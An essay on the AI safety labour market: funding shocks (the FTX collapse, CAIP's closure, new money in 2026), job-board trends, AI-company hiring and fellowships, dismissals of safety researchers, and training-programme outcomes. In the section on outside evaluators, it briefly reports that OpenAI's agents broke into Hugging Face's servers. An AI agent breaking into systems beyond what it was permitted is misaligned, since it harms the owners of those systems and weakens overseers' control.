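A paid trial lets an employer see an applicant's work, and it is open to people without a referee. One reader of Marais suggested that organisations hire outsiders for limited projects, such as writing a communications strategy or reviewing templates for legal agreements. Even if the person didn't suit the organisation, the organisation would have the finished work and the worker would have something to show the next employer. Marais was considering a service to connect freelancers with AI safety organisations.

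In grantmaking, the Survival and Flourishing Fund already hires people for a month or two at a time. Another proposal would let many more people start by making very small grants, and funders would then give larger budgets to the best grantmakers. Coefficient could then judge a candidate on actual decisions, though it might take years to learn whether some of the grants had worked.

Trials take up supervisors' time too, so an organisation can run only a few. In-person trials lasting several days are difficult for people who need a visa or can't leave another job. At least three of the professionals in the second study had already given up secure, well-paid positions to try to enter the field. Short contracts with remote, part-time work would exclude fewer applicants.

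Employers could also spend less effort on finding the best candidate. A technology professional in the second study said the most efficient large companies made an offer to the first person who met every requirement. One of Coefficient's critics suggested setting a minimum standard and choosing at random from everyone who met it. In the invented hiring round, a random choice among the 25 finalists would produce a good hire 64 per cent of the time. An organisation that could end a bad match quickly and cheaply might accept those odds, but one that needed to be 75 per cent sure would still leave the post empty.

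## What happened to jobs when funding fell and when it rose

AI safety lost a major funder in 2022, and its funding has risen steeply since 2025. These changes help test explanations for the field's thin job market. If money is the main limit on hiring, organisations should cut posts when they lose grants and add posts when they gain them. If experienced people are scarcer than money, extra funding should mostly raise pay, lengthen searches or go unspent. Employers who can't tell which applicants are good would also struggle to turn money into staff, so the funding changes can't easily distinguish poor assessment from a shortage of experienced people.

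How much of a funding increase goes into new posts rather than higher pay depends on how many more suitable people join when pay rises. Suppose organisations spend their whole salary budget and each 1 per cent rise in pay attracts about ε per cent more suitable people. If the budget triples, the number of staff grows by a factor of 3^(ε/(1+ε)) and pay by a factor of 3^(1/(1+ε)).

| ε | Staff after the budget triples | Pay after the budget triples |
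|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody new joins) | unchanged | 3 times as high |
| 1 | 1.7 times as many | 1.7 times as high |
| 4 | 2.4 times as many | 1.25 times as high |
| Very large | 3 times as many | unchanged |

Over a year or two, the elasticity of labour supply (ε) is probably low for people with long experience in AI safety and much higher for beginners. When funding falls, employers seldom cut salaries, so a team that loses a third of its budget will usually lose about a third of its staff.

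### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, mostly for causes other than AI. Someone who later went through its grants database estimated that it granted about $32 million for AI safety between February and August. By the same person's count, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023, so the Future Fund had quickly become one of the field's main sources of money.

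FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's leaders resigned that week and said they would probably be unable to honour many of their grants. Payments had already stopped by 9 November, according to *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, a grantee's account. Another $15 million had gone to Longview Philanthropy, itself a funder, so the damage could have spread to groups that had never dealt with FTX.

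Some recipients had the money but were afraid to use it. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some university researchers never received the funds they had expected, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. An organisation trying to repay its grant could have a year's salaries in the bank and still be unable to hire.

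In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for help. It records $753,162 in support for the career plans of individuals who had lost Future Fund grants, enough to pay ten people about $75,000 each. That figure covers all its work on catastrophic risks and leaves out grants to organisations, so it is a poor guide to how many AI safety jobs the collapse ended. Nobody seems to have published a count of the jobs or fellowship places lost.

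The collapse also made Open Philanthropy more selective. It paused most new commitments on long-term risks, including AI, while it decided how far to raise its standard. To set the new bar, its staff ranked nearly all their grants in this area from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-related funders, and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. About 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own past grants, by dollar value, would clearly have qualified, and another 30 per cent would have qualified under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to assess. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) gives 55 per cent as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have qualified.

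Even so, Open Philanthropy expected its total spending on long-term risks to stay level or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. If it had spent $100 million on the earlier grants and then spent the same amount again under the new bar, about $55 million would go to work of the kind it already supported, and $45 million would be free for other projects. Some organisations would lose posts and others would gain them, with little change in the total.

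Open Philanthropy could also have spent more. It calculated that spending roughly 8 per cent of its starting capital each year would use up the money in about 20 years, and its actual spending was about half that rate. Part of the drop in its grants to any one organisation therefore came from a decision to save money for later, and a group just below the new bar was short of money in 2023 even though its most likely funder had more to spend.

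Other funding sources grew at the same time. SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of all it had given to the field since 2019. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a new AI taskforce. These sums may have replaced much of the Future Fund's AI money, but they did not necessarily go to the people who had lost that funding.

### An employer that ran short of people, then money

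The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) went through both kinds of shortage in about a year. It lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. When it launched in June 2023, it had money from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, a programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Its first four team members were volunteers with no political experience.

In 2024 CAIP found it harder to hire people than to raise money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit each new employee, and about one hour to raise the money to pay that person for a year. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. When CAIP tried offering lower salaries, the candidates it attracted had "serious and obvious problems". It eventually built an experienced team, including three specialists with at least ten years each in and around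 Congress, and reached its full size of ten in January 2025.

By May CAIP had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks at its minimum budget of $1.6 million a year, or about $160,000 per employee. Green-Lowe said funding had fallen by more than half. He had unsuccessfully approached eight funders and individual donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's newsletter, Kraus announced that the organisation was closing for lack of funding, though new donations might still revive it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reported the closure.

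In mid-2024 Green-Lowe would have said that CAIP was held back by trouble finding people, and a year later by a lack of money. Surveys of employers, such as the ones behind the claim that experienced people are scarce, can therefore go out of date within a year. Hiring is also slow enough that an organisation may fill its posts just as the money for them runs out. CAIP had employed its full team for only about five months when it exhausted its reserves.

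Closures like this can make experienced people scarcer later. Green-Lowe expected his staff would probably have to find work in other fields. If they did, the next group to lobby Congress on AI risk would have to find and train new people.

### The dispute over advocacy

Green-Lowe thought CAIP had lost its funding largely because grantmakers prefer research to advocacy. In 2025 he counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He went by job titles and public profiles, and he kept the list of names private. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to leave the field, and counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1 to 1. Some researchers do a little lobbying, but after allowing for that he still got nearly 3 to 1.

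He argued that this was the wrong way round, because research on AI policy does good mainly when somebody persuades officials to act on it. An extra researcher therefore adds little if there are few advocates to use the results.

To explain the imbalance, he looked at the careers of AI safety staff at five large funders. Only one person was clearly an expert in political advocacy. Five more might have been, and ten had a little experience. He counted each of the five as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, which gave a total of five experts, compared with 19 people from research backgrounds. He suspected that grantmakers fund the kind of work they know best and don't notice because they have no written scoring system to check their judgement against.

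The similarity between the two ratios is weak evidence for his theory, because a funder with good reasons to prefer research would also tend to hire researchers, who are better at judging it.

The funders gave CAIP different reasons. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe it thought highly of CAIP's policy work but doubted its political skills and lobbying record. It also set an especially high bar for lobbying groups of CAIP's legal type, because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment and money for them is scarce. It said several organisations were doing good advocacy and there were not enough donors to fund them all. Longview said its donors could not pay for all the promising opportunities it had found in AI policy.

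If Open Philanthropy was right about the shortage of donors, an advocate faces a thinner market than a researcher even when grantmakers have no bias. Many American foundations can't fund lobbying groups. A former CAIP employee roughly estimated that direct advocacy gets 2.5 per cent of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, but thought the true share could be from 1 to 15 per cent.

Grantmakers also defended their informal methods. One feared that groups would chase any target they were given, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. Another said that no functional fund had formal grantmaking criteria. Green-Lowe, who had spent five years helping to run scored grant rounds for homelessness services, replied with examples of funders that publish such criteria. His examples refute the second claim, but the results of AI policy work may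 be harder to measure than the number of people a homelessness service houses, because they may take years to appear.

The former employee wanted more money for advocacy but put more of the blame on CAIP itself. People familiar with the funders told this employee that CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in unsuitable jobs. Early members also disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left. If that account is right, the readily available funding in 2024 contributed to the shortage the following year, because CAIP hired as fast as it could while donors were willing to pay.

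Another commenter warned against stepping in when so many informed funders had declined. The commenter argued that funders often have reasons they can't publish, so a less informed donor is likely to fund the projects that they rightly avoided. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted specific criticisms, but none of the funders had given him any.

SFF had supported CAIP and several other advocacy groups, so not every large funder opposed this kind of work. But its support was not enough to keep ten people employed after other donors withdrew. Those ten clearly lost their jobs for lack of money. Whether the field as a whole lost ten jobs depends on where the money went instead. If Open Philanthropy and Longview spent it on staff at groups they considered better, the total may hardly have changed.

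### The new money in 2026

Manifund's forecasts of funders' giving in 2026 add up to more than three times what the same funders gave in 2025. Coefficient accounts for 46 per cent of the expected increase and the OpenAI Foundation, a new funder, for another 19 per cent.

Forecasts like these can change a lot within months. In the summer of 2026, one estimate of Longview's total for the year was $350 million, based on doubling the rise in a figure on its website over the first six months. The later forecast was $200 million. The forecast for SFF rose from $30 million to $64 million.

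The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. By that summer the foundation had announced $130 million in grants across all its causes and planned to give $1 billion during the year. It had about two people working on AI safety grants. If the total were $250 million, each would direct $125 million, more than five times as much as a member of Coefficient's AI teams. They could manage that by making a few very large grants, which would help established organisations expand but do little for small ones.

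Money from Anthropic's staff and founders will take longer to create jobs. The co-founders' pledge doesn't pay any salaries yet, and employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait several months before they can sell shares. Suppose an employee waits six months to sell, then takes three months to choose a fund. If the fund needs three months to approve a grant and the grantee needs three months to hire, the new person starts 15 months after the listing. An organisation confident of getting the money could hire earlier, but CAIP's experience shows that this is risky.

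The adviser who wants more large funders has put the possible windfall from AI companies at more than $37 billion, across all causes. Coefficient and GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025. Even if both grew fivefold within two years, which he thinks unlikely, they would together give only $7 billion a year. Most of the windfall would then remain unspent, as one would expect if grantmakers are scarcer than money. But donors might also choose to save it, as Open Philanthropy did in 2023, so a large unspent balance would not by itself prove a shortage of grantmakers.

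Early signs from 2026 are mixed. Epoch AI is using its new grant to expand, but many good small projects still lack money, and Coefficient reports a shortage of people.

### Job postings from 2023 to 2026

The longest public record of vacancies comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67 per cent. The number rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025.

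There seems to be no official monthly series after that, but the monthly average can be roughly estimated from the 3,654 postings counted on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. At the published averages, about 1,890 of them would have appeared by the end of 2024, leaving about 1,760 for the next 15 months, or just under 120 a month. This assumes that both counts cover the same kinds of job, which may not be quite true.

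| Period | AI-related postings a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 105 |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | about 120 (estimate) |

Postings rose in the year after the Future Fund collapsed, but the collapse may still have done harm. The published averages start in 2023, so there is no figure for the months before FTX failed. Many Future Fund grants also went to individuals and small projects whose work would never have appeared on a job board.

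Grants seem to have grown faster than job postings. Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023 and close to $450 million in 2025, more than five times as much, while postings roughly doubled. We would expect such a gap if money were easier to find than people, but the real gap is probably smaller, because the 2023 figures use a narrower definition of AI safety and some large grants from 2025 cover several years of salaries. Part of the money also pays for computing power, so the gap may be weak evidence about hiring.

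Postings also measure new openings, not people employed. Suppose a field has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 leave each year. If new funding lets it add 200 posts in a year, it will advertise 300 jobs. If funding then stays level, the field will advertise only about 120 jobs the next year, to replace leavers, even though nobody has lost a job. The plateau in 2024 could therefore reflect a field still growing steadily.

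The mix of jobs is weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of experienced people is the main limit on hiring. Most of the growth was in roles for people with one to four years' experience, whom 80,000 Hours calls junior, and people with five to nine. If a lack of supervisors had stopped employers from hiring juniors, junior openings would probably have grown more slowly. But someone with four years' experience may need little supervision, and entry-level openings remained scarce. 80,000 Hours also often heard from employers who wanted very experienced people but might not advertise for them.

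Some of the increase may come from how the board finds jobs. Its staff got better at finding them over the years. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings, and the new ranking could have led staff to look harder for policy jobs. 80,000 Hours also says it may find nonprofit vacancies more easily than other vacancies because it is a nonprofit itself.

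Public interest and AI progress make it harder still to isolate the effect of grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. Over the following year, governments began hiring for new AI bodies, and in early 2024 company and government postings each briefly outnumbered nonprofit postings. Employers paid for many of these jobs from taxes or revenue, and might have created them regardless of philanthropy. Donors probably gave more because of the same events, so grants and postings could have risen together even if neither caused the other.

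Open Philanthropy's ranking from early 2023 could support a much better test. Organisations just above and just below its new bar were presumably about equally good, but only those above it could count on money. If they later hired many more people than those below it, a lack of grants had been limiting hiring. Open Philanthropy gave little public detail about how individual grants ranked, although several grantees, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, offered to let it publish their rankings.

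## Whether AI companies enlarge the market or drain it

AI companies can create safety jobs without waiting for a grantmaker. They also have more computing power than most independent organisations, and models that few outsiders can study before release. Critics say the companies take the experienced people whom nonprofits and governments need to train newcomers. A company might both enlarge the market and drain it, for example by hiring three beginners and, in the same month, hiring away the person who would have supervised two others at a nonprofit.

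### How many people work on safety at the companies

In March 2026 Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Roughly 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column. That leaves around 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

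The September 2025 headcount listed only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hiring is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in six months, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The 2025 headcount was meant to include only people working full-time on technical safety, even though this missed staff who spend part of their time on it. Mentat complains that Olson's count has no clear definition of safety. Replacing the 85 with her figure would raise the estimated size of the technical field from 614 people to about 900, and these companies' share of it from 14 to 41 per cent.

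The companies could add many more safety posts by dividing their staff differently. If the four raised the share of staff working on safety from 3.4 to 5 per cent, they would need about 180 more people in those posts. That is more than the technical staff of UK AISI, METR, Apart Research and Goodfire combined.

They can also close a team quickly. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team called Superalignment, but it dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. According to TNW, a technology news site, it then closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In a statement quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied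 disbanding the team and said the people leading this work all reported to its head of safety.

Closing a team doesn't always remove jobs, because its members may move elsewhere in the company. Olson still counted about 200 safety staff at OpenAI after the first three closures. But a researcher who joined to work on one problem may have to work on another or leave.

### Research posts and product posts

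The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 described two kinds of safety job at the leading AI companies. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and other staff build those ideas into products, work that MATS calls implementation. For example, if a researcher finds a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, an implementation engineer has to make the method work in the product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

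Outsiders have a better chance at the research posts, especially if they specialise in something such as testing language models or are strongly committed to the company's mission. The companies fill implementation posts largely from their existing engineers, who already know the systems and usually have years of industry experience. According to MATS, nobody can study implementation work outside a leading AI company, so newcomers can't easily prepare for it. One suggestion from the interviews was that fellowships give participants a large shared codebase, where they could practise making changes that other engineers depend on.

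A company can therefore expand its safety staff without offering outsiders many jobs. If it adds 20 posts and fills 15 of them from within, outsiders can compete for only five. But the 15 engineers who transfer already worked for the company, so moving them takes nobody away from nonprofits. If much of the companies' growth is in implementation, the total number of posts overstates both how much that growth helps applicants and how much it harms nonprofits.

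### Fellowships as recruitment

Anthropic runs a fellowship that has become one of the main ways into its research posts. It planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for the pilot in 2024, and says more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. Fellows don't need a PhD or previous machine learning experience. They spend four months on a research project they choose from ideas proposed by Anthropic's mentors. Over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship.

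More than 35 per cent of past fellows, probably around 70 people, went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. Anthropic's figure for the first cohort was more than 40 per cent, so the share may have fallen a little as the programme grew, while the number of hires rose several times over. By comparison, the 53 nonprofits in the job-board data advertised only about 14 posts a year for people who could both do research and write software. Anthropic says it has also helped many other fellows into safety work elsewhere, but it gives no number. Its announcement also leaves out the number of applicants, so the chance of getting a place is unclear.

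Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. Over four months, each fellow costs Anthropic about $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing, plus mentors' time. In summer 2026 MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, along with housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. The Center for AI Policy needed about $160,000 a year for each member of its experienced team, including overheads. So Anthropic pays trainees more, on an annual basis, than some nonprofits spend in total on an experienced employee, although programmers and lobbyists work in different labour markets.

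The fellowship also gives Anthropic four months to watch people work before it offers them a job. Some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to identify researchers who could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A nonprofit considering a former Anthropic fellow can judge only from published work and a mentor's reference, and Anthropic may already have hired the fellows it liked best. Built In reports that 25 to 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer. If so, most of those who got one probably accepted it.

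OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship in April. The first round runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. They can use OpenAI's models but can't access its internal systems, so they are unlikely to learn much about implementation. Applicants had to name referees, which may have favoured people already known in the field. The announcement doesn't include the number of places, and the first fellows haven't finished, so it is too early to tell how many OpenAI will hire.

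Independent fellowships also supply people to AI companies, but it is hard to know how many. In a 2025 MATS survey, 50 to 100 per cent of alumni were at a leading AI company, depending on the cohort. These figures are unreliable because each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The categories also overlap, since all 18 respondents from the latest cohort counted as working at a leading company and 17 of them also counted as working at an AI safety organisation. In the survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, one respondent thought most fellowships already served as internship programmes for the companies. This person didn't object but wanted the field to do more.

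### Competition for experienced people

When a senior researcher leaves a nonprofit, it can also lose the capacity to supervise junior staff. Suppose ten senior researchers move from nonprofits to an AI company, and each could have supervised two juniors. The nonprofits lose the ten seniors and room for 20 juniors. At the company, each senior mentors two fellows a year. If the company hires 35 per cent of those 20 fellows, seven get jobs there and the other 13 look elsewhere. The field then has more trained people, but the nonprofits have less room to employ them.

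If the company recruited its senior staff from ordinary software firms instead, the nonprofits would not lose anyone. Nobody seems to have published a count of the senior people AI companies have hired from nonprofits or governments, so the size of the drain is unknown.

Even without that count, nonprofits have reason to worry about competition. They usually can't match a large company's pay, so they rely on people who care about the work. But Anthropic offers a mission too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company seemed to have attracted some top engineers through its commitment to safety, the freedom it gave researchers, flexible working and clear career paths. For someone who wants to reduce AI risk and thinks Anthropic does so, a job there may be a close substitute for one at a nonprofit, with higher pay, but not for someone who thinks the company makes the risk worse.

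Companies give some of this experience back. MATS fellows have mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a researcher who joins a company can still train people for the rest of the field. Some staff later start their own organisations. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he planned to found or join a policy nonprofit (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). An earlier group of OpenAI safety staff left to start Anthropic, which became a large new employer but also another competitor for experienced people.

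Companies also create work for independent organisations by letting them inspect AI systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. This could create more jobs at groups like METR, but those jobs would depend partly on the companies' continued cooperation.

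### The power to object or leave

Employees who disagree with their company about safety can more easily object or leave if they can find another job. Someone who tests unreleased models for catastrophic risks may have only a few possible employers. Suppose a researcher earning $300,000 a year thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of being fired for raising a concern. If finding a similar job would take a month, the expected loss of pay is $2,500. If it would take a year, the expected loss is $30,000, which may be enough to keep some people quiet.

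Employers can add to this cost. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For a researcher with $1 million in shares, a 10 per cent chance of losing them would add $100,000 to the expected cost of leaving and speaking out. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. In a June 2024 open letter, former employees said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

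Limits on publishing can also make it harder for researchers to leave, because people outside the company see less of their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He thought the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. Brundage left partly because of limits on publishing.

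Disputes over dismissals are hard for outsiders to judge. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about the risk of foreign spies stealing OpenAI's technology, and had received a formal warning for sharing it with the board. In an interview summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also said the company had questioned him at length about his views on safety and security before dismissing him.

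In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each researcher's account:

- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
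- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work, she said, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It denied punishing them for speaking out and said it agreed with their recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company calling the case a "breach of trust".

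OpenAI has not released enough detail for outsiders to tell which account is right. The three said they feared their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, which could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons. Staff who don't know what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong can't tell how much they may say to METR, so they may say less than the rules allow. If so, they would also lose some contact with people who might otherwise hire them.

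Many employees at AI companies have still been willing to criticise their industry. In July 2026, more than a thousand signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, though signing with so many others is much safer than raising a complaint alone.

Prominent researchers who left OpenAI by choice seem to have found comparable work easily. John Schulman, who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines, a new AI company, in February 2025. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines a few months after leaving, the newsletter Obsolete reported. Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026). Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, also went to Anthropic, which now quotes him in its advertisement for fellows.

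These moves count against the idea that a few employers can trap their senior staff. When companies compete for the same people, an unhappy researcher at one can get a job at another. But the four are among the best-known people in the field, and they all went to other AI companies, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a junior researcher or to someone who no longer wants to work for any AI company.

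People whom a company has dismissed may find it harder to get a new job. Many safety employers rely on references, so a public accusation of mishandling information could put some off. However, METR and Redwood know Korbak's work first-hand and can judge it on that basis. The NPR and ABC News reports don't mention new jobs for any of the three, but both appeared within about two weeks of the dismissals, which is too soon to show whether the three had trouble finding work.

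### Whether company jobs count as AI safety jobs

People in the field disagree about which company jobs count as safety work. At OpenAI, for example, Vallone worked on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental-health distress. This is safety work in the ordinary sense, but someone worried mainly about humans losing control of AI might not count it. Including such jobs makes the field look larger, but it doesn't mean there are more jobs for people who want to study loss of control.

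The label can also cover work that makes AI more powerful. The Anthropic fellowship starting in January 2027 has five tracks, according to an engineering school's careers page (USC Viterbi, 2026). Three cover AI safety, AI security, and economics and policy. The other two cover reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and the performance of machine-learning systems. Work in those two tracks can help with safety research, but it can also make models more capable. Three early MATS alumni told the programme they were working on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first large stage of a model's training, and another worked on both pretraining and alignment there.

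The main argument for counting company jobs is that the companies decide how the most capable models behave. A researcher at a nonprofit may find a better safeguard, but it protects users only if a company's engineers make it work in the product. Critics such as Oliver Habryka of Lightcone reply that people who join these companies often make matters worse. A job on a company's safety team could still add to the risk it was meant to reduce if it helps the company release more powerful models sooner.

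For job seekers, whether they would accept one of these posts matters more than what to call it. The three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board show how many openings people with different skills would lose by ruling out the six AI companies in the data.

| Skill | All postings | At AI companies | Share lost by ruling out AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 683 | 314 | 46% |
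| Software engineering | 758 | 253 | 33% |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 111 | 31% |
| Research | 1,571 | 239 | 15% |
| Policy | 890 | 90 | 10% |
| Operations | 702 | 42 | 6% |

An operations manager who refuses to work for an AI company gives up a very small share of openings, while a security specialist gives up nearly half. The same refusal would leave a researcher who can write software with about 84 openings a year instead of 120. Because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it considers useful, people with stricter standards would accept fewer of the company jobs in the table, and people with looser standards could find others that it doesn't list.

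## Whether training programmes lead to jobs

People usually enter AI safety research through several training programmes. A newcomer might start with BlueDot Impact's introductory course, then learn technical skills at a bootcamp such as ARENA. They might then join SPAR, a remote research programme that people can do part-time, followed by a full-time fellowship such as MATS. Many fellows also get an extension, which funds a few more months of their research before they look for a job.

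Introductory courses can be easy to get into. A Cambridge group that ran an early course on AI alignment offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. Fellowships have become much harder to enter. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen to 4.3 per cent by summer 2025, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows only a slight rise, to 5.7 per cent, in summer 2026.

Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3 per cent of applicants, and its *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* describes rates below 5 per cent as very common in AI safety. SPAR, which Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. According to a comment on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, a rejected applicant to ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, had heard that more than 3,000 people applied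 for 30 places.

| Programme and round | Applications | Places or offers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Cambridge alignment course | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| MATS, summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| SPAR, autumn 2026 | 6,000 | over 500 | over 8% |
| Pivotal, typical round | – | – | about 3% |
| ERA, winter 2026 (hearsay) | over 3,000 | 30 | about 1% |

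These rates make the competition look somewhat worse than it is. Kairos says that many of the extra applications are weak, though the number of strong ones has also risen. The rates also count every application separately, even when one person applies to several fellowships. If the same 1,000 people applied to ten fellowships with 50 places each, every fellowship would accept 5 per cent, but together they would have places for half the applicants.

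Applying to many programmes takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) gives a first-hand account of an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours, 13 of them spent on questions from individual research groups. MATS has since moved mentor selection to after a central review. In summer 2026, about 1,400 of the 2,203 applicants did not reach mentor selection.

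### What the programmes report

In an advertisement for its next fellowship, MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. In *Where do AI Safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. About 80 per cent seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

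Other programmes publish similar claims with less detail. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

| Programme | Reported outcome | Caveat |
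|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security | Comes from a recruitment post |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Appears only in an appeal to donors |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months | Does not define such a role |
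| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time posts at core AI safety organisations | Gives no total number of participants |

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed evaluations of MATS but had not published them. If so, the main funder may know much more than applicants and other donors. The audit also prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application.

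### Who answers, and what counts as AI safety work

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46 per cent, responded. Richards reported that 78 per cent of those 72 were working on AI alignment. About 85 people did not answer, and alumni with good news about their careers were probably more likely to respond. The true share could range from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

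Clay did not need people to answer a survey, but he could find only those who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. Someone who has left the field has less reason to list the fellowship. If the profiles cover half the alumni, and only 40 per cent of the rest work in AI safety, the share of all alumni working in the field falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Some of the profiles also belong to people who were still on a fellowship.

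The definition of AI safety work makes at least as much difference. Clay had no formal definition and judged many cases by eye, with help from AI tools. The 78 per cent in MATS's 2024 survey combines 49 per cent who were working or interning on alignment with 29 per cent doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers contribute to the field without filling a post, and many need a new grant every few months.

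A training programme could truthfully report that most of its alumni work on AI safety even if safety organisations have hired very few of them. Among a group that finished a MATS extension in 2024, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, according to MATS, but only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a PhD and 17 per cent had not found a job. The extension had just 36 participants, and some of them may have found posts later.

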